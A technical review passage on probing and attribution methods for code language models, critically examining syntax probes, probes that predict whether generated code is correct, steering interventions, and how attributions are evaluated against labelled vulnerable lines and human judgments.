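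Joining two tokens' hidden states end to end, as they did for the data-flow task and for a task on whether two tokens share a parent, can also produce extra clusters. As an invented example, suppose each state is a single number, 0 or 1, and two tokens are related if their numbers match. The related pairs are then (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the unrelated pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The line between the related pairs crosses the line between the unrelated pairs at (0.5, 0.5), so two clusters cannot separate the labels. Each state still encodes its value in the simplest possible way, and the non-linearity comes from comparing the tokens.

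The same problem may explain why Troshin and Chirkova got similar results from a linear classifier and a small neural network in every task except data flow, where the network did much better. A linear classifier adds up a score from each token and cannot check whether two tokens match.

### Why AST-Probe and DirectProbe disagree

The choice of layer explains only part of the disagreement. AST-Probe's results come from each model's best layer, while Anand and colleagues emphasise results from the last layer. Moving from layer 12 to layer 5 raises GraphCodeBERT's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.08 for pairs with any token, but accuracy still declines with distance.

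The decoders also fit different shapes. As an invented example, suppose two pairs of tokens at tree distance 4 have projected differences of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and a pair at distance 2 has (1.41, 0). The squared lengths are 4, 4 and about 2, so a structural probe gets all three right. But (1.41, 0) lies on the line between (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so DirectProbe has to put the two pairs at distance 4 in separate clusters. With many directions and only 5,200 training pairs, new pairs can easily fall nearest to a cluster with the wrong label. A tree encoded exactly as the structural probe assumes could therefore be classed as non-linear and poorly encoded by DirectProbe.

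DirectProbe works with the full hidden states, including information unrelated to syntax, while AST-Probe first searches for a subspace that leaves most of this information out. Anand and colleagues found in two-dimensional plots that the states group by token type, so `def` is not close to its brackets and colon. If token type dominates the distances between states, it will affect any method that relies on the nearest cluster.

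Finally, the tasks differ in difficulty. AST-Probe compares only neighbouring tokens and builds the tree from the order of the results. Its F1 score covers all nodes, and a program has many small ones, such as `len(xs)`. A probe could therefore score 0.75 and still make frequent errors on large nodes, where a keyword is far from the identifiers it governs. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado leave for future work an analysis of which parts of the tree the probe gets wrong.

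The two sets of results are compatible. A suitable decoder can recover much of the syntax tree from small code models of 2020 to 2023, but links between keywords and distant identifiers are harder to recover. The results do not establish that models encode the whole tree, or that they fail to encode these links. Running both decoders on the same token pairs, in the same layer and subspace, would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

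### Probes on newer and larger models

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, probed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which are far larger than the models above. A linear classifier predicted each token's node type in five programming languages. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then recovered. Yin and colleagues conclude that lower layers handle surface syntax and middle layers hold more abstract meaning.

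This dip may be compatible with AST-Probe's peak in the middle layers, because the two probes predict different labels. Yin and colleagues predict a token's node type, which depends heavily on its text, and the early layers have hardly transformed that text. AST-Probe recovers a tree, which takes context that builds up over several layers. Yin and colleagues describe neither a control task nor a baseline that sees only the token, so the dip could mean that syntax becomes harder to decode or only that the token's own text does. Their programs include solutions to the same problems in all five languages. If versions of one solution in similar languages were in both the training and test sets, accuracy would be too high at every layer.

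The effects of fine-tuning vary more than the earlier studies suggested. Anand and colleagues found syntax harder to recover from fine-tuned models. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, applied DirectProbe to RoCoder, a small transformer, and to a similarly sized model that mixes tokens without attention. RoCoder also lost information in its final layers. But after fine-tuning to infer variable types, its states represented short-range syntax better than before, presumably because this task requires it.

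Neither study repeats the recovery of whole trees on a model with billions of parameters. *CoHalLo* (2025) maps hidden states to syntax trees in much the same way, but uses the trees to locate faulty parts of generated code.

### Decodable information may go unused

A probe might still recover the loop, its bound and the access to `xs[i]` from the hidden states of the invented detector that relies on the name `subtotal`. The network would then encode those facts without using them to produce the 0.94 for "buggy". A probe is a new component trained separately, and the model's later layers don't necessarily use the same directions.

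A probe can recover structure that was of little use to the model in training. RoBERTa was trained on English, yet AST-Probe recovers the syntax trees of Go programs from it with an F1 of 0.77. For natural language, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested a range of models and found that how accurately probes recovered parse trees did not broadly explain how well the models handled specific grammatical phenomena.

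Fine-tuning experiments suggest something similar for code. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART, a 140-million-parameter model, for five tasks. The amount of information that probes could decode fell most in the versions trained to detect defects or duplicate code, and hardly at all in the version trained to translate programs. Troshin and Chirkova suspect that these classifiers came to rely on spurious features. Whatever the reason, a good deal of what probes could find in the original model was not needed for classification.

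Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. In experiments by Yin and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, activity specific to Python was a poor guide to which neurons the model needs to write Python. An existing method, which selects neurons only by when they are active, identified 2,752 as specific to Python. Switching them off lowered the share of Python problems solved within three attempts from 46 to 43 per cent, and harmed JavaScript performance far more. Yin and colleagues' own method also takes into account how strongly each neuron affects the model's error. Switching off the 4,656 neurons it selected lowered the Python result to 8 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the same number of random neurons.

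Yin and colleagues did not run such a test on the information their syntax probe found. One could remove AST-Probe's 128-dimensional subspace from a generator's hidden states and count how often the generated code no longer parses. Removing a random subspace of the same size would be the control. So far, interventions on hidden states have been used more in work on whether generated code is correct.

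### Information from other positions

Attention mixes the tokens' vectors, so a probe applied to the `1` on line 3 may detect that it belongs to the argument of `range`, which is information the token alone does not contain. AST-Probe's score for Python rises from 0.36 on CodeBERT's input vectors to 0.75 on its fifth layer, which suggests that over half of the fifth-layer score depends on this mixing. Colouring tokens by how well a probe works on their hidden states would show where information is stored, but a reader could easily mistake this for where the information came from.

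Troshin and Chirkova masked different parts of the code and found that hiding punctuation reduced probe performance most in almost every task, while hiding keywords made little difference. The model may store structural information at brackets and semicolons. But masking a bracket also removes a cue that the other tokens' states depend on, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

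The probe's output can help trace where the information at a token's position came from. One can use the log-probability the probe assigns to "argument of `range`" at the position of `1` as the target score and change the input one token at a time. If replacing `range` with another function name lowers the score sharply and replacing `1` with `2` barely changes it, the information at `1` came mainly from `range`.

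## Probes for the correctness of generated code

A probe can also predict whether generated code works. Suppose a model has just written `sum_list` with the faulty `+ 1`, computing a hidden state for every token. A probe trained on the hidden states from thousands of earlier programs can use these new states to estimate whether the function will pass its tests. The training labels come from running the earlier programs, so "correct" means that a program passes every test its benchmark provides.

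### OPENIA

In January 2025, Bui, Vu and colleagues introduced such a probe, OPENIA, in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*. They used five code models, ranging from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and had each generate ten solutions per task on three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain short standalone functions, and DevEval contains functions from real software projects.

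In the main experiment, OPENIA uses one vector per solution, the last layer's hidden state at the last generated token, which can attend to the prompt and the whole answer. A neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units uses this vector to classify the solution as correct or incorrect. One baseline feeds the same network an encoding of the finished code from CodeBERT or CodeT5+. Another prompts a language model, either the generator or the separate reasoning model o4-mini, to judge whether the code is correct.

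In the hardest test on short functions, the probe was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third column is calculated from the number of correct and incorrect solutions.

| Code model | OPENIA | Always the more common label | CodeT5+ | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 66 | 53 | 47 | 93 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 65 | 79 | 66 | 94 |
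| Code Llama 7B | 69 | 61 | 63 | 97 |
| Code Llama 13B | 64 | 59 | 62 | 95 |
| Magicoder 7B | 56 | 73 | 54 | 94 |

For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, answering "correct" every time would have beaten the OPENIA probe on benchmarks it had not trained on. The probe did better on new tasks from a benchmark it had trained on, where its accuracy was 73 to 79 per cent, compared with 66 to 70 per cent for CodeT5+. Bui and colleagues attribute part of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks to prompt format, which differs by benchmark. In a preliminary test, training on mixed prompts raised accuracy from 68 to 72 per cent.

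On DevEval, OPENIA's accuracy was 75 to 86 per cent, but 75 to 88 per cent of the solutions were wrong, so always answering "incorrect" would have done about as well. The headline claim of a threefold improvement on this benchmark compares OPENIA with a generator judging its own code. Such judges were very weak. On HumanEval, Magicoder's accuracy was 27 per cent, the same as if it had called every solution incorrect.

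Index errors like the one in `sum_list` were the hardest kind for OPENIA to detect. Its F1 score was 0.73 for them and 0.82 for solutions that ran but returned a wrong result. Bui and colleagues suggest that index errors depend on values that only exist when the program runs. But there were only 19 index errors, and an F1 of 0.73 corresponds to finding 11 of them, so the gap could be due to chance.

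### Predictions before the code exists

A probe that compares solutions to different tasks can succeed by recognising hard tasks. Suppose a generator solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A probe that labels every solution to the first task "correct" and every solution to the second "incorrect" is right 90 per cent of the time, but it can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same task.

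OPENIA's results suggest that the probe's performance depends largely on task difficulty. Bui and colleagues compared four positions: the first and last tokens of the answer, and the first and last tokens of the code within it. In Magicoder's last layer, the F1 score was between 0.74 and 0.78 at all four. At the answer's first token, the model has read the task but written no code, so its hidden state cannot reflect a fault in that code. A probe can therefore score almost as well from the task alone. In Code Llama, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.75, so information about the code itself may have contributed more.

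The test across programming languages has the same weakness. Bui and colleagues trained the probe on solutions in all languages but one, then tested it on the remaining one. Its average F1 was 0.75, against 0.68 for CodeT5+, and they take this as a sign that the hidden states capture general programming principles. But the HumanEval tasks are the same in every language, so the probe could have learned which tasks the generator tends to fail.

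Choosing among several solutions to the same task removes this confound. Selecting the DeepSeek Coder 6.7B solution with the highest OPENIA score raised the success rate from 63 to 67 per cent on new tasks and from 75 to 77 per cent on a new benchmark. Across three models and all settings, the gains ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points. The hidden states seem to contain some information about individual programs, but much less than the classification accuracy suggests.

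A probe could also use code length as a shortcut. OPENIA's F1 was 0.81 for code of up to 30 tokens, fell to 0.66 for 51 to 70 tokens, and recovered for longer code. Harder tasks usually need longer programs, so length and difficulty are hard to separate. A classifier given only the token count would be an easy baseline to add.

### Learning which hidden states to read

The best layer for OPENIA differed between models. On short functions, it was layer 28 in Magicoder, 20 in DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and 16 in Code Llama 7B, all of which have 32 layers. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, October 2025) presented AutoProbe, which learns to select which internal representations to use.

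AutoProbe takes the hidden states at the same four positions, but from every $k$-th layer. With 32 layers and $k = 4$, this gives 32 hidden states per program. A learned vector $w$ then assigns a weight to each hidden state $h_{l,i}$ from layer $l$ and position $i$:

$$\alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(w \cdot h_{l,i})}{\sum_{l',i'} \exp(w \cdot h_{l',i'})}$$

AutoProbe multiplies each hidden state by its weight, combines the results into one vector, for example by adding them, and passes this vector to a small classifier. Training adjusts $w$ and the classifier together. Because each weight depends on the hidden state, the probe can give more weight to different layers for different programs.

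Vu and colleagues also tested whether AutoProbe could predict if generated code was secure, using labels from two programs that scan code for known weaknesses. Its accuracy was 82 to 91 per cent over six code models, compared with 73 to 87 per cent for OPENIA. The gain was 13 percentage points for Code Llama 13B but only 1 point for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. OPENIA was a weak baseline here, since a classifier that saw only CodeBERT's encoding of the finished code matched or beat it for four of the six models.

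Vu and colleagues also tested the hidden state at each layer and position separately and picked the best one after seeing the results. AutoProbe came within three points of that hidden state's result for every model and beat it for one. So most of AutoProbe's advantage probably comes from finding a good hidden state rather than from combining many. For functional correctness, Vu and colleagues report improvements of up to 111 per cent over other approaches, but this is the largest gap to any competitor, so it doesn't show how much the learned weights add to OPENIA.

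The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ show where the probe read its information, but not which tokens of the program that information came from.

### A direction from pairs of programs

In December 2025, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used something simpler than a neural network: a single direction $v$ in the space of hidden states. A program's score is the length of its hidden state's projection onto that direction, with a sign:

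$$s(x) = \frac{v \cdot h(x)}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

To find the direction, the method pairs a correct and an incorrect program for the same task, runs the model on each, and takes the hidden states at the last token. It subtracts one state from the other, centres the differences by subtracting their mean, and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the centred differences vary most. It then sets the sign of the direction so that correct programs mostly score higher. It repeats this for every layer and uses a separate set of tasks to choose the layer.

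A simpler construction subtracts the mean hidden state of the incorrect programs from that of the correct ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

The two methods can give very different directions. In this invented example, hidden states have two dimensions. The first reflects the code's length and the second its correctness, but the researcher doesn't know this.

| Task | Correct program | Incorrect program | Difference | Centred difference |
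|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |

Correctness adds 2 to the second coordinate in every pair. Centring removes this constant, so PCA returns (1, 0), which measures only length. The difference of means is (1, 2), which points mostly towards correctness but partly towards length, because the correct programs happened to be longer on average.

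The effect of centring depends on the order of subtraction, which Ribeiro and Devanbu's description doesn't specify. If every difference is included with both signs, the mean is zero and centring changes nothing. PCA then returns a multiple of (2, 1), which still favours length because length varies more than correctness. The next table gives scores for three new versions of `sum_list`. The scores omit the division by $\lVert v \rVert$, which doesn't affect the ranking.

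| Version | Hidden state | PCA, (1, 0) | PCA with both signs, (2, 1) | Difference of means, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 3) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Buggy, same length | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Buggy, much longer | (6, 1) | 6 | 13 | 8 |

The difference of means separates the two short versions clearly, but even it scores the long buggy version higher than the correct one. PCA loses the correctness signal if something else varies more, and the difference of means mixes that signal with any other systematic difference between the two groups.

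### Picking one program out of four

Ribeiro and Devanbu tested the PCA direction on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama). For each task, they used the direction to pick the correct program from four candidates, so chance accuracy was 25 per cent. Their random baseline scored 27.5 per cent on BigCodeBench and 30.6 per cent on HumanEval. The best accuracy for each model and benchmark ranged from 41 per cent (CodeLlama on HumanEval) to 63 per cent (Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval). Prompting the models for their confidence in each candidate gave 41 per cent at best.

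All four candidates were written for the same task, so task difficulty can't explain these results, but style can. The correct candidate was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the other three were failed attempts by language models. A direction that only separated code written by language models from other code would score well without detecting any faults.

The candidates on BigCodeBench differed in more than correctness. When Ribeiro and Devanbu ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each program, the reference solution came first in only 5 to 6 per cent of tasks, far below chance. The models evidently assigned higher probability to other models' code than to the reference solution. On HumanEval, the reference solution came first in 21 to 37 per cent of tasks, close to chance.

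A second experiment used ten candidate solutions written by the model itself, which makes a difference in style much less likely. On BigCodeBench, selecting with a direction fitted on the benchmark's other tasks gave a correct program less often than random selection did, for all four models. For Mistral, it succeeded on 1.4 per cent of the 367 tasks, compared with 3.5 per cent for random selection. These are only about 5 and 13 tasks, so the direction may not be worse than chance, but the result did not repeat the 50 to 56 per cent from the first experiment.

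Directions fitted on a few synthetic tasks beat random selection for three of the four models, also by small margins. Results on HumanEval varied widely. The direction fitted on that benchmark raised Qwen's success rate from 64.5 per cent with random selection to 85.1, but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9 to 63.6. Ribeiro and Devanbu conclude that the models represent correctness internally, but leave open whether this reflects an understanding of the code's logic or surface patterns that correlate with correctness.

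### The same signal in 576 configurations

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues followed this up in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (August 2026), using the same four models and two benchmarks. They varied the construction (PCA or difference of means), where they read the hidden state (the last token or an average over the response), the prompts for fitting and testing, and the source of the fitting data. Together with the models and benchmarks, these choices give 576 configurations.

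No configuration was best throughout, and comparing the places where the probe read the model's activations shows why. Accuracy over the four models, using the difference of means and a prompt that didn't mention correctness, was as follows.

| Benchmark | Last token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48–54% | 71–77% |
| HumanEval | 65–75% | 50–64% |

The construction method was the only choice for which the same option did best on both benchmarks. When Ribeiro and colleagues fitted the difference of means on other tasks from the same benchmark, it averaged 56.7 per cent on BigCodeBench and 52.8 per cent on HumanEval. PCA averaged about 47 per cent on each, inferred from the averages over both methods (52 and 50 per cent). This advantage depends on the fitting data, since the two methods were within a few points of each other when fitted on pairs from the MBPP+ benchmark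 or from synthetic tasks.

The choice of fitting data accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, but only 18 per cent on HumanEval. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52 per cent with fitting data from the same benchmark, 35 per cent with MBPP+, and 22 per cent with synthetic tasks, which is no better than guessing. If the direction represented correctness in general, accuracy should have fallen less when the fitting data changed.

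The format of the prompt also seems to matter. The earlier study joined the parts of each prompt as plain text, while the follow-up used structured prompts, including each model's chat format. With the other settings unchanged, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 40 to 43 per cent, down from 50 to 56. Ribeiro and colleagues were able to reproduce the published results, so the prompts are the likely cause of the drop.

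### Faults in isolation

In the follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to remove the difference in style from the fitting data. They used 20 mutation operators to introduce one small fault into each copy of a correct program. One operator replaces `a` with `a + 1`, which would give a correct `sum_list` its bug. Others swap a comparison, change a constant or delete a statement. They kept only the mutants that failed the benchmark's tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

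A direction fitted to these pairs should reflect the fault and little else. The tests used new pairs of the same kind, where guessing is right half the time, and the original choice among four programs, where it is right a quarter of the time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the difference of means.

| Direction fitted to | New mutant pairs | Four candidates, BigCodeBench | Four candidates, HumanEval |
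|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts, same benchmark | not tested | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| BigCodeBench mutants | 83.3 | 19.6 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval mutants | 71.6 | 22.2 | 47.6 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction separated programs from their mutants well but did worse than guessing when choosing among candidates. This was partly because the layer that best separates mutants is not the best for ranking candidates. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised accuracy to 32.9 per cent, still far below 56.7 per cent. Using PCA or more pairs made almost no difference. On HumanEval, the loss was only about five points.

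Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different problem from judging independent solutions. The results fit this conclusion, but there is also a more specific explanation. A mutation usually makes code less natural. For example, `range(len(xs) + 1)` is less common than `range(len(xs))`. The direction may therefore partly measure how unlikely the code is under the model. Such a direction would tend to rank the correct program too low on BigCodeBench, where the reference solutions were less likely under the models than the failed attempts. This is consistent with the below-chance result of 19.6 per cent. The effect would be smaller on HumanEval, where the reference solutions were not unusual in this way.

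Surprise alone can't explain the mutant direction's performance, because the direction reached 47.6 per cent on HumanEval, while the models' own probabilities reached only 21 to 37 per cent. The simplest check would be to rank each program and its mutant by probability. If this also separates about 83 per cent of the pairs, the direction adds little to the model's probabilities.

Another experiment tested the role of style more directly. Ribeiro and colleagues had a larger Qwen model rewrite the mutants without changing their behaviour, and kept the rewrites that failed in the same way as the originals. Adding these programs to the fitting data left accuracy at 19.0 per cent on BigCodeBench and 48.5 per cent on HumanEval. The researchers infer that the direction doesn't depend on surface features such as names. The result also counts against the simplest explanation based on style, because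 giving some incorrect programs a language model's style, as in the benchmark, did not improve accuracy. But a rewritten mutant probably stays closer to the reference solution than an independent attempt does, so differences in algorithm and structure could still matter.

A cleaner test would fit and evaluate the direction on correct and incorrect solutions that the same model wrote for the same task. That would remove most differences in authorship while keeping the mistakes that models really make.

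### Removing or steering the direction

As with probes for syntax, a direction can predict correctness even if the model doesn't use it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they characterise the direction only by its accuracy. They point to other studies that trace correctness through a model's internal features, or that steer a model along a direction for security vulnerabilities.

There are two basic interventions. Removal subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along $v$, and steering adds a chosen amount $\lambda$ of it:

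$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \lambda \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

After either change, the model continues computing from the new state. If the direction matters, removing it should change the output more than removing a random direction does.

In the two-dimensional example, $v = (1, 2)$ and the short buggy version has the state (1, 1). Removing the component along $v$ turns this state into (0.4, −0.2), which has a score of zero. This changes both coordinates, so it also removes some information about length. If the model then wrote worse code, the loss of either kind of information could be responsible. Removing a direction fitted to length alone would be a useful second control.

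The position of the intervention also matters. A generator computes the hidden state at the end of `sum_list` after it has written `+ 1`, so that state can't have caused the mistake. Changing it can affect only later text, such as a comment on the code or a verdict on its correctness. To test whether the model uses a correctness signal while writing the code, one would have to intervene just after `len(xs)` and compare the probabilities of `+` and `):` as the next token. A direction fitted to the last tokens of finished programs may not represent correctness at that position.

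### Attributing the probe's score to tokens

One can find which tokens a correctness probe responds to by using its score $s(x)$ as the target score, as with a syntax probe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting `+ 1` from the short buggy version moves its hidden state from (1, 1) to (0.5, 3). With $v = (1, 2)$ and no division by its length, the score rises from 3 to 6.5, so `+ 1` has an attribution of −3.5. The correctness coordinate contributes −4 and the length coordinate +0.5, because the deletion also made the program shorter. In a real model one cannot observe these two contributions separately, but one could estimate the length contribution by deleting harmless code of the same length.

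Even a faithful attribution of the probe's score explains only the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured how much such an attribution can differ from what the model itself depends on. They fitted probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter text model from 2019. The probes' inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

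They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a variant of input times gradient to attribute a small neural probe's score to 116 of these features. Then they changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None reliably predicted the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they identify the features the model uses.

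Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment at known places. They then scored how well the attributions ranked the features affected by the edit above others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.79 after adding a clause with a clear sentiment, but 0.52 after deleting the one word that carried the sentiment.

If the same holds for code, faults caused by missing code will be a particular problem. About 31 per cent of the BigCodeBench mutants were made by deleting a statement. A missing line has no tokens in the program, so an attribution can only highlight the code around it.

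## Testing attributions against labelled lines, human attention and masking scores

An attribution method returns scores for any input, whether or not the scores are faithful, so researchers have to check them against something else. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods. One in three relied entirely on anecdotes to evaluate their methods, and only one in seven ran a user study. Researchers working on code have mostly compared attributions with lines known to be flawed, with the words or code that people focus on, or with the change in output after deleting the highest-scoring tokens.

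### Labelled lines

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned three detectors (CodeBERT, LineVul and a small CodeT5) on each of three datasets of C and C++ functions (BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul). They tested all of them on functions from BigVul, where labels mark the flawed lines. They scored the lines by first-layer attention, last-layer attention, AttnLRP and integrated gradients.

Their measure, detection alignment, is a fuzzy version of the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union. Let $r_l$ be the score of line $l$ after rescaling to between 0 and 1, and let $g_l$ be 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other:

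$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

The numerator is the total score of the flawed lines. The denominator is the number of flawed lines plus the total score of all other lines. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0. The table leaves out LineVul trained on PrimeVul, whose F1 score was below 0.01.

| Training set | Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
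|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
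| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

LineVul trained on BigVul found vulnerable functions with an F1 of 0.91, but its alignment with the flawed lines was only 0.085 to 0.121. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct warnings are due to lines that are not vulnerable.

An attribution method can rank the lines perfectly and still have an alignment of only 0.12. Suppose a 20-line function has one flawed line, which gets the top score of 1.0, while the other 19 lines average 0.4. The alignment is then 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.4) = 1/8.6, or 0.12. The table compares this with other invented cases.

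| Lines | Flawed line's score | Other lines' scores | Flawed line's rank | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 on average | 1 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 on average | 1 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.5 | one at 1.0, the rest 0.05 on average | 2 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.5 | random, 0.5 on average | about 10 | 0.05 |

The third attribution ranks a harmless line highest but still has higher alignment than the first attribution, because its scores are more concentrated. The second attribution is as good as the first, but its alignment is a fifth as high because the function is longer.

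One of Pintore and colleagues' examples has the same problem. In a function with a possible buffer overflow, the flawed line, which calls `strcpy`, scored 0.35, while the scores of all other lines added up to 7.39. The alignment was therefore 0.35/8.39, or 0.04. If the flawed line had scored 1 and the other scores had stayed the same, the alignment would still have been only 0.12. A rank-based measure, like the top-ten test in LineVul's original evaluation, would be easier to interpret. Pintore and colleagues also don't report what alignment random scores or line length would give, so it is hard to tell how far 0.12 is from chance.

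The Devign results are the best reason to doubt alignment as a measure. The detectors trained on Devign had F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.13, while calling every test function vulnerable would give about 0.11. Yet with AttnLRP and integrated gradients, their alignment was 0.105 to 0.138, compared with 0.078 to 0.096 for the two detectors with an F1 above 0.9. If alignment measured how much successful detection depends on the flaw, detectors that can hardly detect anything should not score higher on it. Pintore and colleagues found a correlation of −0.61 between F1 and alignment, but with so few models it was not statistically significant.

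The near-zero values for PrimeVul partly reflect missed functions, but CodeBERT's value is hard to explain that way. Its F1 of 0.17 means it found at least 9 per cent of the vulnerable functions. Its average alignment with first-layer attention was 0.00004 over all vulnerable functions, so the average over the ones it found was at most about 0.0005. Random line scores would align far better, so the F1 and the alignment may not come from the same predictions.

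The printed formula for attention cannot have produced the table either, because it gives every token the same score. The first and last layers would then have identical alignments, but CodeBERT's were 0.124 and 0.094. Only the released code can show which sum the experiments used. The printed formula for integrated gradients also leaves out the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, and without it the scores don't add up to the change in output.

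The detectors' length limit also truncated many of the test functions, and the labels are noisy. Earlier work put the accuracy of Devign's "vulnerable" labels at only 24 per cent, although Pintore and colleagues used Devign only for training. BigVul's line labels come from the code changes that fixed each flaw, and a flaw can have several fixes. For example, a programmer could repair `sum_list` by deleting `+ 1` on line 3 or by adding a check before line 4. The first fix marks line 3 as flawed, but the second adds code without changing any existing line.

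### A poor detector or a poor attribution?

Even with a better measure and perfect labels, low alignment could mean either that the detector relies on the wrong lines or that the attribution misidentifies the lines the detector relies on. Rawal and colleagues object more generally to comparing explanations with a fixed answer, because it stays the same when the model changes. For `sum_list`, the label is line 3 whether a detector responds to the loop bound or to the name `subtotal`. A faithful attribution for the name-based detector will therefore score badly, while a method that highlights every loop bound would score well for both.

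Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not guarantee insight into the phenomenon the model was trained on. For example, when a faithful attribution for a detector with an F1 of 0.91 highlights `subtotal`, we learn about the detector but not about the bug.

Pintore and colleagues suggest choosing the attribution method by separate tests, so that low alignment is more likely to reflect the detector than the attribution method. A more direct check is to repair the labelled line and run the detector again. If the detector still outputs "vulnerable", as Das and colleagues' detectors usually did, it is at fault whatever the attribution highlights. If the probability drops sharply but the attribution gave the line a low score, the attribution probably missed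 something, although the repair may also have removed a pattern other than the flaw.

In the `strcpy` example, CodeBERT's attention favoured a harmless line that called `memcpy`. Of 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, 766 contain `memcpy` and 36 contain `strcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. But `memcpy` may be just as common in Devign's harmless functions, and first-layer attention does not depend on the predicted label. Replacing the `memcpy` call with an equivalent loop and running the detector again would provide better evidence.

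Marchetto (2024) also found that the features used by deep-learning detectors only partly match the causes of vulnerabilities. Developers who only want to find the flawed line may not need an attribution. Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and Ampatzoglou trained a model to return the vulnerable lines directly, and on BigVul it significantly outperformed an explanation-based baseline in accuracy and cost-effectiveness. Such a model can locate flaws, but it doesn't explain another detector's warning.

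### Words that programmers consider important

Kou and colleagues studied whether models that write Python rely on the same words in a task description as people do. Two of the researchers marked the important words in all 1,138 descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP. On average they marked 7 of about 30 words, mostly operations, conditions and properties such as "first" or "every". The labels cover only the English descriptions, so the study cannot show whether attributions identify the right part of a program.

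The twelve attribution methods were SHAP, replacement of single tokens by BERT, four gradient methods and six ways of adding up attention. The gradient and attention methods summed scores either while the model processed the description or while it generated the code. Kou and colleagues then compared the highest-scoring tokens with the marked words. They computed F1 and also Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For eight of the twelve methods, the table gives averages over five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters.

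| Method | F1, top 5 (%) | F1, top 10 (%) | Alpha, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by BERT | 45.7 | 51.4 | 0.26 |
| Input times gradient, writing | 38.3 | 47.9 | 0.31 |
| Saliency, writing | 37.5 | 46.7 | 0.29 |
| Attention, last layer, writing | 30.9 | 47.2 | 0.27 |
| Attention, all layers, writing | 33.2 | 46.4 | 0.25 |
| Attention, first layer, writing | 26.9 | 43.4 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 30.6 | 41.5 | 0.18 |
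| Attention, all layers, reading | 24.4 | 39.8 | 0.14 |

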